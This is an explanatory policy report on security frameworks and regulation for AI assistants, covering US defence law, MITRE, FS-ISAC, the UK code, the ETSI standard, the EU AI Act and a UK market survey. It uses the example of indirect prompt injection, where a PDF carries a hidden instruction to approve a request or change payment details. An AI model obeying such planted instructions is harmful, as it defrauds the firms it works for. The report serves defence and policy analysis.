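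Congress used the defence policy law for 2026 to require the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that contractors supply, covering risks such as tampering, data poisoning and theft. The law also required a progress report by June 2026. The framework will bind suppliers only when it appears in their contracts.

Until then, security assessors can use MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report*, which connects attacks in the ATLAS catalogue to NIST standards that government assessors already use. For example, NIST's catalogue of controls includes "least privilege", which means giving each user only the access they need. To apply this control to AI, assessors have to think of the AI as a user. An assessor who knows about prompt injection can then ask why an AI assistant that reads suppliers' emails can also open weapon designs.

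### The same attack on a bank and a small manufacturer

A bank might use an AI assistant to summarise documents from loan applicants, and a manufacturer with 40 staff might use one to read suppliers' quotations and place orders. Either assistant could receive a PDF with a hidden instruction to approve the request or change the account to be paid, but the two firms would find very different help with this threat.

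| | Bank | Small manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the attack | Several pages written for its industry | General guidance for all industries |
| Advice on limiting the assistant | Access rules for financial data | General advice to restrict permissions |
| Responsibility for a bought product | In Singapore, the bank is accountable | Depends largely on the contract |
| Outside checks | Supervisors and auditors | Usually none, unless a customer asks |

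The bank could start with FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), which devotes about seven pages to prompt injection and has a separate section on instructions that arrive indirectly, as in the PDF. FINOS, a non-profit that supports open-source software in finance, includes prompt injection in its numbered list of risks. The defences it lists include limiting data access by role and applying the original documents' access rules to the AI system. If the bank followed this advice, an assistant working on one application could not open another customer's file.

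The manufacturer has to find the advice itself. The December guidance on OT mentions prompt injection, but the agencies wrote it for critical infrastructure. The EU's NIS2 Directive sets general cyber security duties for some manufacturers but usually exempts those with fewer than 50 staff. The most suitable document may be the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which is also for small firms, charities, local authorities and organisations planning to buy AI. Nobody has to send the guide to the manufacturer, and no regulator will check whether the owner has read it.

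Still, the manufacturer may have an easier job than the bank, because a bank with thousands of applications could not check every step by hand. The manufacturer's main obstacle is that nobody has told it that it would be worth having a person approve every order and every change of payment details, which might take a few minutes a day.

### The British code and the European standard

The British government published its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. The voluntary code has 13 principles covering an AI system's life cycle from design to disposal. The European standards body ETSI based a standard on it, EN 304 223, adopted in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

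ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It assigns most duties to developers, system operators (who deploy or maintain an AI system) and data custodians (who control the data). It also defines end-users, whom these groups have to inform and protect.

It isn't always obvious which group a firm belongs to. The furniture retailer bought its assistant as a service, so the software company that runs it is a system operator. But the retailer chose to connect the assistant to its email and refunds, which probably makes the retailer an operator too. It would then have to train its staff in AI security, keep logs, and write and test a plan for incidents. If it counted only as an end-user, nearly all of this would fall to the software company. The two companies would need to settle the question in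 their contract, because otherwise each could assume the other was doing the work.

The first principle is to raise awareness of threats. Organisations have to include AI security in their training, tailor it to people's jobs and keep all staff aware of the latest AI threats. ETSI recommends bulletins or newsletters for this.

A later requirement could do more for awareness because it makes firms pass on what they know. Developers who identify a threat they can't resolve must tell system operators, who must tell end-users. If a developer found that it could not reliably block hidden instructions, the retailer's staff should hear about it. ETSI also recommends that the message describe the possible impact and what to do. This would close one of the largest gaps between developers and their customers, but only where every firm in the chain follows the standard.

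Developers and operators must also limit an AI system that interacts with other systems to the permissions it needs, and assess the risks of those permissions. This requirement addresses the retailer's main weakness, because the retailer would have to justify letting the assistant open attachments and issue refunds without approval.

The standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction, so a reader could miss its connection to the requirements. Prompt injection would count as an "adversarial attack", which systems must withstand, but the requirement on analysing threats gives three other examples (data poisoning and two ways of extracting information about training data). A small firm that used those examples as a checklist would leave out prompt injection.

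The standard is not law. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no directive or regulation behind it. A firm that follows the standard can't assume it complies with the EU AI Act. But ETSI has published a separate method for checking whether a system meets the standard, so a large customer could require it in a contract and ask for proof.

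### Security duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act creates binding duties, mainly for companies that provide AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must guard against poisoned data, tampered components, inputs that make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the equipment they run on, test the models against attack, and report serious incidents.

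In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before many of those duties would have applied, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The table's dates for high-risk systems come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Type of AI | Example | Security duties apply from |
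|---|---|---|
| The most powerful general-purpose models | A leading language model | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay came partly because companies did not yet have the standards and guidelines needed to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. A law that only requires systems to resist attacks is hard to follow if nobody has agreed how to test for resistance. In the meantime, firms can install high-risk systems whose makers have no duty under Article 15.

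The Act will do little for the retailer even after 2028. An assistant that answers questions about orders is unlikely to count as high-risk. Article 55 may cover the language model inside it, which would make theft of the model less likely but would not control how the assistant handles a fake receipt.

### Whether firms can buy help

A firm without specialists could pay another company to secure its AI. To find out what was on offer, the British government commissioned a survey of 50 companies that sell AI security services. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports the results of the survey, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026.

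Some 92% of the sellers had heard of the AI code and 86% had heard of the ETSI standard. About half said they used each document when creating or selling services, but only 16% referred to the code when dealing with clients. The respondents were specialists who agreed to answer a government survey, so their customers probably know much less.

Clients can buy help with most of the code, especially for the early stages of a system's life. Among sellers, 78% had at least one service with a main aim of helping clients assess threats to their AI, and 77% had one with a main aim of testing. Services for systems already in use were patchier, and 27% of sellers offered nothing for disposing of data and models safely. Small sellers typically had only one or two AI services, most often penetration testing (staged attacks to find weaknesses).

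Of 236 services, 35% were free and 37% cost at least £50,000 a year. DSIT concluded that this range of prices made cost less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That conclusion is optimistic for AI security, because the free services may be basic tools or extras that come with a paid product. A £50,000 service would have to prevent 500 refunds of £100 to pay for itself at the furniture retailer.

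Britain also has few specialist sellers. DSIT counted 111, up from 66 a year earlier. About 1.4 million British businesses have employees, and if 21% of them use AI, there is one specialist seller for roughly every 2,600 businesses that use it. Most of these businesses need only simple advice, which an ordinary IT provider could give if it knew about the threats.

The sellers said they were short of customers. About 70% would offer more if demand rose substantially, and 51% said legislation would encourage them to. When clients showed little interest, sellers said it was because the clients did not see security as a priority, underestimated the danger or thought their existing defences were enough. Companies that sell security have a commercial reason to say this, but people who build AI told researchers similar things.

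### Whether requirements work better than warnings

A regulator has a list of the firms it supervises and can ask each of them for evidence, unlike an agency that publishes a warning. A large customer can do the same with its suppliers. Some sellers in DSIT's survey suggested making compliance with the AI code a condition of winning contracts, or having insurers demand certain protections.

Older rules support the claim that requirements reach more firms than voluntary schemes do. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, applied to almost every business and allowed large fines. In the British government's survey the following year, 30% of businesses said they had changed their cyber security because of it. Cyber Essentials, a certificate that is voluntary for most firms, had reached only about 3% of businesses by 2025, more than ten years after its launch.

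The same survey also supports the main objection to requirements, that they produce paperwork. Of the businesses that made changes because of the GDPR, about 60% had written new policies, while far fewer had trained staff or changed their firewalls. A firm could likewise respond to a rule on AI security by writing an AI policy without changing its AI assistant's permissions.

Even outside checks can miss the problem. Shops that take payment cards must follow the card industry's security standard. Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen the details of about 40 million cards. Firms can also let their defences weaken between assessments. Verizon, a telecoms company that assesses firms against the standard, reported that only 28% of organisations in its 2019 data had stayed fully compliant.

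Self-certification is even weaker. Before the Pentagon introduced its current scheme, contractors largely certified their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general examined a sample of them and found they had not consistently put the required protections in place.

Studies that compare many organisations provide better evidence on results. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) compared American states that passed laws on reporting data breaches at different times, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2014) studied more than 2,000 American healthcare organisations and found that those that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures later. The benefit was smaller when regulation had forced the investment.

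Requirements probably improve security, but by less than their reach suggests. They should work best when they demand a result that someone can check. For example, a regulator could require a firm to send its AI assistant a harmless hidden instruction every three months and record what happens. This would be harder to satisfy with paperwork than a requirement to have an AI policy, and staff would learn about the attack by running the test.

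Overlapping demands are mainly a problem for large firms. A bank with offices in New York, London, Frankfurt and Singapore has to consider four sets of expectations, each with its own vocabulary and dates. The Treasury's framework reduces the duplication by drawing on other rules, including the AI Act and Singapore's guidelines, as a diagram by the consultancy KPMG shows. One test record might therefore satisfy several supervisors. But cross-references don't remove differences between the rules, such as whether a recommendation is compulsory.

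### Industries without guidance of their own

Retail, hospitality, haulage, estate agency and general manufacturing appear to have no widely used guidance on attacks on AI. Most have no single regulator responsible for their cyber security, so no one has the job of deciding which attacks are relevant and who must act on them. Retail and transport firms are also among the British businesses least likely to look for outside information on cyber threats.

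These industries don't each need 230 controls. A trade association for furniture shops, for example, could fit the basic precautions for an AI assistant on one page. It may be faster to work through the software companies that supply these shops. If a few large retail chains refused to buy assistants that did not meet the ETSI standard, suppliers would have a reason to change the products they also sell to small shops.
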